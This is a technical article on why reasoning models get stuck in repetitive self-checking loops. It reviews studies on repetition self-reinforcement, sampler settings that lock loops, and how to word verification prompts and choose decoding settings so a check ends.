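A model's confirmation of its own answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each group must stay together. The model writes that 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, but the two groups can stand in only two orders, so the answer should be 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440.

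### Checking facts the model does not know

A model can check a multiplication by working it out again from the question, but it can't work out the title of a television episode that way. If it hasn't learned the title, reasoning for longer won't help.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw endless self-correction over facts of this kind in long runs of the two larger Gemma 4 models, 26B and 31B. In one run, the 31B model generated thousands of tokens trying to name the sixth episode of *The Wire*. It proposed "The Detail", rejected it, and returned to the same title. The rejection was correct, because "The Detail" is the second episode and the sixth is called "The Wire". The model identified its error but did not produce a better title.

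Lazaridis and colleagues think a lack of precise knowledge may explain these loops, but they have not established the cause. Two of their results fit this explanation. Prompts for the US states and the chemical elements, which the models know well, produced no detected loops in the shorter runs. When the researchers edited the two larger models to suppress exact repetition, the failures in long runs mostly became endless self-correction with varied wording. If exact repetition had been the only problem, the edited models should have been able to finish.

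They also tried switching off parts of the 26B model that seemed to drive the self-correction. This removed the verbatim loops late in its responses but caused failures on prompts that had worked before, so the same parts may also be needed for useful checking. A more direct test of the knowledge explanation would be to put the missing title in the prompt and see whether the loop stops.

The models in these experiments corrected themselves without being asked to, but a request to verify could have the same effect. In the shorter runs, the 31B model often looped on *The Wire* with thinking on and never with it off. If a user asked it to verify a list it had written with thinking off, it might start correcting titles that it had simply listed the first time. This is an inference, but a fairly plausible one, because the model cannot complete such a check from memory.

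### When nothing ends the check

A check normally ends only when the model reaches a verdict and that verdict makes it stop. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a small model reaches the verdict. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries 40 − 14 − 20 and labels it "(not 28)". It tries more combinations until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, labels that "(this works)", and gives its answer.

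A simple classifier could usually detect from the model's hidden states whether an attempt had succeeded, before the model wrote the label. Its accuracy was generally above 90% from the first few layers onwards. In the last layers, the hidden states after a correct attempt were close to words such as "success" and "yes", while those after a wrong attempt were close to "not" and Chinese words with similar meanings. Lee and colleagues could also make the model declare success after a wrong attempt, or failure after a correct one, by adding the classifier's direction to the hidden states.

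They traced the signal to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number when the model had found a solution. Switching off as few as three of these made the model treat a correct solution as a failed attempt. Switching off other small sets of heads had the same effect, so the three are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

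A model in this state could pass over the solution and keep searching. Three numbers allow only a limited number of combinations, so the model would eventually have to repeat itself or give up. A missing success signal is therefore one possible cause of a loop, at least in this puzzle.

Unlike the puzzle, most requests to check an answer don't include the correct result. When a user asks a model to check 17 × 24, the only 408 in the conversation is the one the model wrote. If the model compared its new result with that number, copying the number would always pass the check. Lee and colleagues found similar components in R1-distilled Qwen 14B, a general reasoning model, but this doesn't show how such a model checks an answer when it has no target to compare it with.

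The request "Verify your answer" also has no stopping condition, which may be why loops happen. Two rather different kinds of examples support this hypothesis.

Sometimes the model never accepts an answer. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct graph colourings it was shown, and Gemma 4 31B kept rejecting its own episode title. In other cases, the model accepts the answer but continues anyway. Phi-4-reasoning found its answer, then repeatedly wrote that it would present it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview repeatedly found that its function worked, then moved on to the next power of two.

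If loops mostly came from answers that the model never accepts, they should be concentrated on questions it cannot answer or check. Most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested did loop more on hard problems. If models instead have trouble stopping after a successful check, easy questions should produce loops too, as they did with the Phi-4 reasoning models. A stopping condition in the prompt might help with this second problem by making the model more likely to end its response after a successful check. It could also tell the model to give up on finding a missing episode title, but it would not supply the title.

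A missing stopping condition probably matters only when something else already makes stopping unlikely, such as greedy decoding or a fact that the model cannot recall. Models usually finish their responses without being told when to stop, because they have learned from examples that end. GPT-5 never looped when it followed the CAD instructions, which set no limit on the number of attempts.

Adding a fourth group to the experiment in the previous section would test the hypothesis. The message for this group could be "Please verify the answer you gave above once, then stop." If this group looped less often than the group told only to verify, the missing stopping condition would be at least part of the cause of the loops.

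## Why a loop rarely ends by itself

A verbatim loop ends as soon as the sampler picks one token that breaks the pattern. The end-of-response token would end the loop about 408, and "So" in place of "Let" might too. Over 200 copies of 20 tokens each, the sampler has about 4,000 chances to pick something else. It rarely does, because each copy makes the next one more probable. Many samplers also discard improbable tokens, which can eventually leave the repeating token as the only choice.

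### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) named this the self-reinforcement effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. Holtzman and colleagues had already noticed it, but Xu's team measured it systematically. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then gave it a sentence such as "I love oranges." several times, followed by "I love". They compared the probability of "oranges" at that point with its probability when the text contained no earlier copy of the sentence. They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, with up to 100 copies of each.

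A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With more copies, the average probability kept rising until it levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, so the sentence doesn't have to make sense. The probability rose faster and reached a higher level for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so much.

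Chen and Wang extended the measurement in 2026 to 200 copies and eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report the log-odds of the repeating token, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is its probability. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical value ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. At 6, the chance of any other token is about 1 in 400, and at 18 it is about 1 in 66 million.

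Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the most recent tokens and make the token that followed more probable. Copying is useful when a long text needs the same name or number again. In a loop, every earlier copy raises the probability of the same next token.

The same build-up occurs in loops that models start by themselves. Pipis and colleagues plotted the highest next-token probability as OpenThinker-3 1.5B worked on the letter pairs and the eight-digit numbers. In both cases, this probability climbed towards 1 once the final loop began. Self-reinforcement also explains why the word that opens each confirmation becomes more and more probable in the trace where a model keeps confirming the answer 49.

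### How a few looping examples can teach a model to loop

A model can learn this behaviour from very little data. Pipis and colleagues returned to their star-graph puzzle, in which the training walks jump back to the start with probability 0.3. They replaced about 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the root. The new model behaved normally at first, but the more often it jumped back, the more likely it was to do so again, with the probability rising towards 1. Without the looping examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted downward.

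A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose that one walk in 1,000 always jumps back at the root, and the others do so with probability 0.3. After n jumps in a row, the odds that the walk is one of the looping ones are

0.001 / (0.999 × 0.3^n).

After five jumps, the odds that the walk is a looping one are 0.41, a probability of 29%. The best prediction for another jump is then 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.3 = 0.50. After ten jumps, this prediction rises to 0.996. Almost every training walk that has jumped back ten times in a row is a looping one, so the model is right to predict another jump. But here the model is predicting its own output, so its prediction makes the loop continue.

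At temperature 0.2, the looping examples raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 and lowered accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%. They had much less effect in the other version of the puzzle, where the model keeps choosing the same arm. There, Pipis and colleagues had to make 1% of the examples loop. Under greedy decoding, the probability of the most visited arm then rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. With sampling, the model usually tried another arm before the probability could rise this way, so repeated visits increased only slightly. Self-reinforcement seems to strengthen existing loops more than it creates new ones.

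Pipis and colleagues suggest that large language models may learn the same thing from the occasional web page that repeats a passage many times, but they did not test this.

### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues found that the entropy of the next-token probabilities dropped abruptly towards zero as R1-distilled Qwen 14B and Qwen3-8B entered loops. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens, and it is zero when one token has all of it.

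The hidden states also nearly stopped changing from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the states for the same token in successive copies of the repeated text, such as a "But" that opened each paragraph. The cosine similarity between these states, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. The model was therefore doing nearly the same computation in every cycle, which explains why simple classifiers can reliably recognise a running loop.

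Duan and colleagues also sorted the hidden states of whole sentences into 200 groups and tracked the order in which the model moved through them. The sequence of groups, like the meaning of the sentences, began to repeat before the exact wording did.

Duan and colleagues think attention keeps the loop going. Both models attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, which they define as the last 128. In the loop about 408, seven copies are enough to fill those 128 tokens. Nearly everything that gets much attention, apart from the beginning of the text, is then a copy of the same three sentences. As the copies accumulated in real loops, the repeated tokens received increasing attention.

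This observation alone does not show that attention sustains the loop, because the recent text in any loop is repetition, and a model that always attends to recent text would show the same increase. Removing the copies is a better test. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a program that edits the cache, where the model stores its results for earlier tokens for the attention heads to reuse. When the program detected a loop, it deleted the repeated stretch and let the model continue. On prompts designed to cause loops, this lowered the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points. The program also deleted some other text, so removing the copies may not explain the whole drop, but the result supports the idea that loops depend on what the model can still attend to.

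The tests used greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. One set of prompts contained instructions for the model to write a draft, correct itself, expand the draft and repeat the process. These prompts resemble a verification prompt, except that they include an explicit instruction to repeat.

### The chance of another twenty copies

Chen and Wang give an exact formula for how long a verbatim loop will last. As long as the model keeps copying, the text at each point is known in advance, so the chance of the next copied token is a fixed number for a given model and sampler. Suppose the repeating unit has L tokens, and let q_{j,l} be the chance that the sampler picks the l-th token correctly when the text already contains j complete copies. The chance of completing one more copy is

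Q_j = q_{j,1} × q_{j,2} × … × q_{j,L}.

Starting from k copies, the chance of at least m more is

Q_k × Q_{k+1} × … × Q_{k+m−1}.

Researchers can use this formula without waiting for a loop to happen. They can write the copies into the text themselves, read off the model's probabilities and multiply them. In one check, Chen and Wang calculated a survival probability of 0.786 and measured 0.789 by sampling.

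The table shows the results for a ten-token unit if every token has the same chance.

| Chance of each token | 20 more copies (200 tokens) | 400 more copies (4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

If each token has a 0.99 probability of continuing the loop, the loop will probably end soon, but at 0.9999 it will probably last for the rest of a 4,000-token budget. Self-reinforcement can raise a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999.

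A single uncertain token can make a loop much more likely to end. If nine of the ten tokens each have a 0.9999 chance of being repeated and the tenth has a 0.9 chance, the chance of 20 more copies is only 0.12, slightly less than if all ten were at 0.99. Most loops therefore have a few places, probably at the start of a sentence, where the model is most likely to leave.

A loop is also easier to escape near its start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) had a Llama model write 1,000 continuations and found where each loop began. The researchers changed only the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

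Sampling can have a similar effect near the start of a loop. On the eight-digit numbers, even the teacher model got stuck on "7 + 6 + 4 = 17" under greedy decoding. When Pipis and colleagues sampled from the same point at temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 10 of the student's finished the count. At temperature 1, those figures rose to 42 and 27.

A model can leave a verbatim loop without recovering. The formula counts any different token as an exit, even one that leads to a paraphrase of the same doubt. While working on the letter pairs, OpenThinker-3 1.5B briefly left one loop and then entered another.

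### When the sampler removes the way out

A position in a loop is locked if the sampler can pick only the repeating token there. The chance of continuing is then exactly 1, however small a probability the model gives to the alternatives. Let q be the model's probability for the repeating token. Chen and Wang show when each kind of sampler locks a position:

- Greedy decoding locks it when the repeating token is more probable than every other token. A q of 0.4 can be enough.
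- Top-p sampling, with p above one half, locks it when q is at least p. The repeating token then reaches the required total alone, so the sampler drops all the others.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the top one. With a fraction of 0.1, it locks the position when the strongest alternative has less than a tenth of q.

Pure sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, so the model always has some chance of leaving the loop. Because exp(u/t) is greater than zero for any finite score u and any temperature t above zero, every token could be chosen. The smallest chance of leaving that Chen and Wang measured at any position was about 2 in 10 trillion.

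The next table assumes that only two tokens are possible, one that continues the repetition and one that ends the response. The first column gives the model's probability for the repeating token, and the others show how often each sampler picks it.

| Model's probability | Pure sampling, temperature 1 | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
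| 80% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small increase in q can therefore remove the model's chance of leaving the loop. Under top-p 0.9, the model in this example has an 11% chance of ending its response when q is 0.89, but no chance when q is 0.90.

Lowering the temperature first makes the lock set in sooner. At temperature 0.7, the odds of the repeating token against each alternative are raised to the power 1/0.7. If one alternative has all the remaining probability, the new odds are (q/(1 − q))^(1/0.7), and they must reach 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the position to lock. That requires

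q/(1 − q) ≥ 9^0.7 = 4.66,

so q must be at least 4.66/5.66 = 0.823, not 0.9. If several alternatives share the remaining probability, the lower temperature shrinks their total even more, and the position can lock at a lower q. So 0.823 is always sufficient but not always necessary.

The threshold depends on whether temperature or top-p comes first. The Transformers software library applies temperature first by default, which gives the lower threshold. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, applies top-p first, so the threshold stays at 0.9 whatever the temperature.

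Chen and Wang measured how often locks occur by testing 150 repeated units in each of the eleven models. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the units, depending on the model, were locked at every position through the last ten repetitions measured. Under min-p 0.1, 85% to 100% were locked, and under pure sampling, none were. The typical token passed the top-p threshold after one repetition, but the weakest tokens took longer. Half of the sentences were locked at every position after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

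These figures make loops look more inevitable than they are, because the researchers wrote the copies into the text. A model generating its own text might never produce that many. R1-distilled Qwen 7B had 88% of its units locked at the end, but its average chance of reaching the end from three copies under top-p 0.9 was only 0.09%. For Qwen3-8B, that chance was 70%. Also, most of the units were ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, and the sentences that models repeat by themselves may be more probable from the start.

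A loop can also run to the token limit without any lock. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured texts under each of several settings. With the recommended settings, which include top-p, 59 of Qwen3-4B's responses and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped to the 3,000-token limit. With pure sampling at temperature 0.6, where no position can lock, 53 and 40 still looped to the limit. At temperature 1, the numbers fell to 24 and 0. For these models, the low temperature seems to have mattered more than the lock.

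In theory, a loop can last forever under pure sampling. Suppose the chance of leaving is 20% during the next copy and halves with each copy after that. The chance of never leaving is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × …, or about 0.65. The loop is certain to end only if the chance of leaving doesn't shrink too fast. A repetition penalty can help, though some are too weak to displace the repeated token.

### What this could mean for a restated answer

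Applying these results to the loop about 408 is again an inference. A model probably gets stuck especially easily on a restated answer, because such an answer is predictable and short.

The answer is already in the text, so the model is likely to copy it from the start, and the 2022 experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the probability of copying it would then rise quickly. Short copies also accumulate quickly. If a 20-token answer locked after 5 to 71 repetitions, like the typical sentences in Chen and Wang's test, this would take 100 to 1,420 tokens. By comparison, five copies of a 1,600-token analysis would take 8,000 tokens.

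The model could easily end its response after "The answer is 408.", whereas hardly anything but 408 is likely after "17 × 24 =". Under greedy decoding, the loop still continues if "Let" is the most probable next token, because the position is locked from the first copy. With top-p 0.9, the model would have a few chances to stop. If the sampler's chance of picking "Let" were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 after the first three copies, and the position locked after the fourth, the loop would reach that point in 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28% of cases. If the rest of the unit had also locked by then, the response would continue until its token budget ran out.

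## Writing a verification prompt that comes to an end

A reasoning model already checks its work, so the first decision is whether to ask for another check. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (February 2026), Quanyu Long and colleagues examined how often such checks change anything. They split four reasoning models' chains of thought into steps and had GPT-5 label them. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections, in which the model commented on its own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflections rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of these rechecks changed nothing.

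All four models also reflected most on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those of the AIME and needed less reflection.

However, a recheck that changed nothing was not always unnecessary. The labelling instructions grouped checks that missed a real error with checks that confirmed a correct result, and missed errors are a reason to improve the checks rather than do fewer of them. A person also labelled 1,000 of the reflections and found that 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) had corrected an error, which is consistent with GPT-5's figures.

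Long and colleagues then built a program that interrupts rechecks. When a small classifier detects a sentence that starts a recheck, the program looks up the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000 earlier rechecks. If more than 80% of the similar cases were unnecessary, it inserts "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." A cruder version interrupts every recheck. The table shows the results for 2,294 responses per model on five sets of mathematics problems.

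| Model | Accuracy, no interruptions | Accuracy, every recheck interrupted | Accuracy, selective interruptions | Tokens saved, every recheck | Tokens saved, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11% | 9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 11% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 13% | 9% |

The largest saving, 20.3%, came from the cruder version with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell slightly, from 95.8% to 95.2%, although the abstract reports no loss of accuracy. The selective version saved at most 16.8%, also on MATH-500, and accuracy there rose to 97.2%. Across all the problems, it changed accuracy by 11 to 20 responses out of 2,294 in each model, which could easily be chance. Interrupting every recheck lowered accuracy in all three models, so some of the checks were evidently useful.

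Asking a reasoning model to verify its mathematics again will mostly produce more confirmations. Asking makes more sense when the check can use something the first answer did not, such as a document, a calculator or a second method.

### Telling the model what to do next

The wording of the interruption affected whether the model stopped checking. In one of Long and colleagues' examples, a model is about to check whether two triangles are similar. The program inserts "No need to check." and the model continues with "Wait, but let me check the similarity". The program detects another recheck and inserts the same message. The model then writes that all the steps seem correct and begins to check again. When the program instead inserts the longer message about proceeding to the next step, the model drops the check and continues with the solution.

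Long and colleagues think that words such as "wait" and "maybe" can make a model return to its doubt even after an interruption. They found that messages worked better with wording that treated the matter as settled ("is correct") or told the model to continue ("proceed"). It may also matter that "No need to check" repeats the word "check" and gives the model nothing else to write about.

The program helped keep this loop going, because each new recheck triggered another copy of the message. Long and colleagues therefore turned off its recheck detection for three steps after each interruption. Some looping remained even with the stronger messages. The researchers counted the rechecks the models started but do not report how many responses ran out of tokens.

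A verification prompt can apply the same idea by giving the model something to do next, such as "Write your verdict and end your response." "Don't check more than once" has the same weakness as "No need to check." Applying the idea to prompts is an inference, because the program inserted its messages into the model's reasoning, while a user's instruction comes before the reasoning starts.

Long and colleagues used a separate classifier to detect rechecks because the models often failed to follow instructions for marking them while thinking. An instruction to check once may therefore limit checking in the visible answer but not in the thinking before it.

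### One check with a one-line result

A check that works through a fixed set has a last step, unlike an open-ended request to keep checking. Lazaridis and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B about 4,000 tokens to list the 88 constellations, and it produced a complete list in five of eight runs. Its reasoning included a letter-by-letter check for missing names that ended with "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". By contrast, when Gemini 3 Flash Preview tested powers of two, there was always another one to test.

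After Lazaridis and colleagues edited the model to reduce repetition, it completed this alphabetical check in only one of eight runs. In the other seven, it corrected itself endlessly. The edit could have caused both the incomplete checks and the endless self-correction, so this result doesn't prove that the check ended the reasoning in the original model.

Programs that repeat a check until the answer passes need a limit too. In *When to Rethink* (October 2026), Ziquan Zhu and colleagues had models answer questions about images, judge their own answers and try again if they rejected them, up to a maximum of three answers. With ordinary self-verification on a set of photographs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average of 2.88 answers per question, so it must have used all three in at least 88% of cases. Many of the rejected answers were probably wrong, but the process usually ended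 because it reached the limit.

A verification prompt should ask for a verdict, not a rewritten answer. Rewriting the answer adds another copy of it to the text, and each copy makes the next one more likely. It also gives the model a chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, showed a model a question and the answer it had given, then compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. This check cannot loop because the model writes nothing, but its quality varies greatly.

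Phalod measured the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without the check, the score was the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length. On difficult school science questions, the check raised this measure from 0.555 to 0.886 for Qwen2.5 7B. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. For TinyLlama 1.1B, the measure fell from 0.562 to 0.363, meaning the model tended to give "True" a higher probability for wrong answers than for correct ones.

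The wording of the prompt could determine whether the check was useful. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on the misconception questions, the measure was 0.611 without a check, 0.548 with a plain request for a verdict, and 0.620 with a prompt that described the task as an audit.

### How much the wording matters

Zhu and colleagues also compared eight verification prompts on the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five asked directly for a yes or no verdict, each from a different point of view. The other three had the model first write and answer one, two or three verification questions. The model kept its original answer after a "yes" and tried again after a "no". The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

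| What the prompt asked for | Photographs | Science questions | Images of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 43.4% | 79.8% | 52.8% |
| Whether the answer is correct | 47.2% | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Whether the image directly supports it | 50.8% | 81.9% | 55.7% |
| Whether the evidence it would need is there | 52.4% | 82.2% | 55.3% |
| Whether it fits the question and the whole scene | 52.1% | 81.9% | 57.0% |
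| Whether it contains a mistake | 51.9% | 81.6% | 57.0% |
| One generated question, then a verdict | 51.7% | 81.4% | 53.7% |
| Two generated questions, then a verdict | 50.6% | 80.9% | 52.1% |
| Three generated questions, then a verdict | 50.2% | 80.6% | 51.4% |

On photographs, the direct prompts differed by as much as five percentage points. The one that just asked whether the answer was correct did worst of these on photographs and tables, so saying what to look for seems to help. On the science questions, the wording of the direct prompts made almost no difference.

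Generating more verification questions lowered accuracy on all three datasets. On tables, using two or three questions gave worse results than not checking. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happens because the same model writes the questions and the answers, so its original mistakes can carry over.

Wording alone may not explain these differences. The paper gives exactly the same accuracies for versions of a specially trained system that each kept one of the direct prompts, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Zhu and colleagues also did not count loops.

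### Checking without the draft

Generated questions worked much better for Dhuliawala and colleagues, whose model checked lists of facts. This may be because a list splits naturally into separate facts, whereas a question about a picture usually has one short answer.

Hiding the draft helped on harder lists too, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. The share of correct entries was 0.12 without verification, 0.15 with the draft in view, and 0.22 when the model answered each question in a separate prompt. A fresh context may also help prevent loops, mainly because it contains no earlier copies of the answer or of a failed check. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured only factual accuracy, so this benefit is inferred from how repetition reinforces itself.

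Their results were also worse with yes or no questions. With separate prompts, the share of correct entries was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for open questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim stated in the question, whether or not it was true. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is therefore a better question than "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"

A verification prompt can still ask for a yes or no verdict at the end, once the model can compare the separate answers with the draft. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added an explicit step for this comparison, the factual accuracy score of short biographies rose from 63.7 to 71.4.

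Such checks can also remove correct facts. With the best version of the check, the average number of wrong names per question on the easier lists fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. If completeness matters, it is better to have the model mark doubtful entries than delete them.

### Using outside evidence, and allowing "unresolved"

A check is more informative if it doesn't depend on the process that produced the answer. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends observing a result through a different code path from the one that created it. For instance, a spreadsheet formula can look right but calculate the wrong value, and the error only becomes visible when another program opens the file and reads the cell.

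A tool or document also gives the model new text to work with. In the *Mirror Loop* experiment, a single outside check made successive versions differ more again. For 17 × 24, a calculator returns one number, and the model only needs to compare it with 408. Outside input should make a loop less likely, although a model can still call the same tool repeatedly.

If no outside source is available, the prompt should allow the verdict "unresolved". Gemma 4 31B could reject the title it had given for the sixth episode of *The Wire* but could not find the right one, so it could not satisfy a prompt that accepts only a confirmed or corrected title. The extra verdict also gives models that rarely accept an answer, such as GPT-4 when checking graph colourings, a way to stop.

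Nobody seems to have tested whether this option prevents loops. A model might also use it to avoid checks it could have completed, so a test should count unresolved verdicts on questions the model can answer.

### Circular attempts at a proof

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the long conversations Padhi had with Claude while working on the problems from June to August 2026. Claude would propose a way to simplify a problem, run into an obstacle, and then propose another way that brought back the same obstacle in different notation. Without intervention, this could go on for hours. Each response ended, so these were not repetition loops in the sense used here, but the conversations as a whole resembled paraphrasing loops.

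According to Padhi, two requirements reliably ended the cycles. First, Claude had to state what would show that a proposed approach was wrong. When it could not, the approach was almost always an earlier one in a new form. Second, Claude had to keep a record of the approaches it had ruled out and check each new approach against that record before working on it.

The first requirement would expose the empty check in the 408 example, because "The answer is 408" doesn't name a result that could count against the answer. A check that meets the requirement is "if 408 ÷ 24 is not 17, the answer is wrong."

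The second is aimed at paraphrasing loops. A rejection in the text may not be enough, since Gemma 4 31B returned to "The Detail" after rejecting it. In Padhi's conversations, a person was there to insist that Claude consult the record before going further.

Padhi gives no counts and had no comparison group. In the main example, Claude proposed several reformulations, each of which failed for a different reason. Further argument did not settle the matter. The cycle eventually ended when a calculation from outside the argument showed that every reformulation faced the same bound of roughly 70,000 unknowns.

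Padhi used outside checks on work that seemed successful too. In one case, Claude had built a chain of five steps and verified each against the one before. A script of about twenty lines then compared the final result with seven values that did not depend on the chain, and all seven agreed. Padhi also tried new tools on solved problems first, and found that a routine in a computer algebra library failed on the library's own examples. That error would otherwise have looked like a flaw in the mathematics.

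### Which changes have been tested against loops

The clearest counts of how often a prompt stops a loop come from messages that a program sends after the loop has started. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system in which an open language model runs analyses of genetic sequencing data. When the model keeps repeating a tool call, the program sends it an instruction to write a summary. The program sent this instruction 14 times in six sessions, and the repetition stopped in 12 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the limit on calls.

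A further test compared runs with and without the message, but it used a simulated model programmed to stop when it received the message, so it shows only that the program delivers the message correctly. The real cases resemble the loops that Duan and colleagues interrupted with an instruction to conclude. Most of those loops also ended.

Rewording the original request has worked less well. Lazaridis and colleagues reworded four list prompts for the Gemma 4 models and got 46 loops in 256 runs, compared with 51 in 256 for the original wording. These were not verification prompts, and the new versions still asked for the same facts. This suggests that rephrasing a request is not enough if the task stays the same.

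None of the studies of yes or no verdicts, separate questions or hidden drafts reports a loop rate. It is still reasonable to make these changes, limit the check to one round and allow "unresolved" as an answer, because each change improves accuracy in some settings or removes something that probably contributes to loops.

### Rewriting a prompt line by line

The prompt "Verify your answer carefully and keep checking until you are certain" has several of these problems. The table gives a replacement for each phrase.

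| Original | Replacement | Reason | Evidence about loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Verify your answer" | A new request with only the question and the proposed answer | The model cannot copy its earlier working | None measured |
| "carefully" | "State one result that would show the answer is wrong." | Restating the answer no longer counts as a check | Padhi's account, without counts |
| "and keep checking" | "Test for that result once." | The check has a last step | None measured |
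| "until you are certain" | "Write CORRECT, WRONG or UNRESOLVED on one line, then end your response." | The model can finish without being certain, and knows what to do next | Examples of forward-pointing messages ending rechecks |

For the multiplication, the complete prompt would be:

> Question: What is 17 × 24? Proposed answer: 408. State one result that would show the answer is wrong. Test for that result once. Write CORRECT, WRONG or UNRESOLVED on one line, then end your response.

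A good response could be "If 408 ÷ 24 is not 17, the answer is wrong. 408 ÷ 24 = 17. CORRECT". This prompt has to include the proposed answer for the model to test, so the model could still copy it. To prevent that, a program can send the model only the question, collect a second answer, and compare the two numbers itself.

For the list of episodes, it would be better to send a separate question about each doubtful title, with an episode guide if one is available. Without a guide, "UNRESOLVED" is a more useful result than another guess.

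The prompt deliberately doesn't ask for a corrected answer. If the verdict is "WRONG", the program can request a new answer separately, preferably no more than once or twice. Without a limit, the endless checking would move from the model's response to the program around it.

The rewritten prompt changes several things at once, so even if it produces loops less often than the original, that would not show which change was responsible. Restoring one original phrase at a time would help identify it, and "until you are certain" is a good one to start with.

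## Choosing decoding settings that let the model leave a loop

The wording of a request affects how likely a model is to begin another check, but the decoding settings determine whether it can stop once the checks start to repeat. Users who run a model locally can change all the settings below, while hosted services usually offer only some of them. Temperature is a sensible setting to try first because it is easy to change and does relatively little damage, and penalties are worth trying only if the loops continue.

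### Raise the temperature from zero

With greedy decoding, a slight preference for repeating is enough to keep a loop going. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models and found that all of them looped less often as the temperature rose. The developer whose Gemini requests looped had set the temperature to zero, so raising it would have been the first thing to try.

A higher temperature helps most during the first few copies, when it can keep a short repetition from becoming a long one. A temperature of t divides the log-odds between any two tokens by t. Suppose the log-odds of repeating against stopping are 2 at temperature 1, which gives the model a 12% chance of stopping. At temperature 0.6, the log-odds are 3.33 and the chance falls to 3.4%. Adding top-p at 0.95 reduces the chance to zero, because the repeating token alone has more than 95% of the probability. After many copies,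 the log-odds at temperature 1 might be 12, which leaves about a 1 in 160,000 chance of stopping.

Raising the temperature also doesn't correct what the model has failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues showed this with a version of their star-graph puzzle in which the training walks sometimes tried a wrong arm. At temperature 1, the trained model got out of the loop but still gave the right arm too little probability. Its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal in 72.25% of runs, while a perfect learner with the same budget would almost always succeed.

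Raising the temperature almost completely fixed the problem in the other version of the puzzle, where the model's only flaw was a slight preference for certain arms. Accuracy rose from 44% with greedy decoding to about 99% with sampling. At temperature 1, the walks averaged 29.56 steps, almost the same as a perfect learner's 29.92.

The same probably applies to checking an answer. A model that repeats one wrong step each time it restarts a check may recover if the sampler sometimes picks a different step. But if the model can't recall an episode's title, the sampler has nothing better to pick, so a higher temperature may only vary the wording of the model's doubts. The Gemma 4 models looped over such titles at temperature 0.7.

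A higher temperature also makes mistakes more common, which is a particular problem when the model is checking an answer. If the right digit has a probability of 98% at temperature 1 and one wrong digit has the other 2%, the model writes the wrong digit once in 50 attempts. At temperature 0.5, it does so about once in 2,400.

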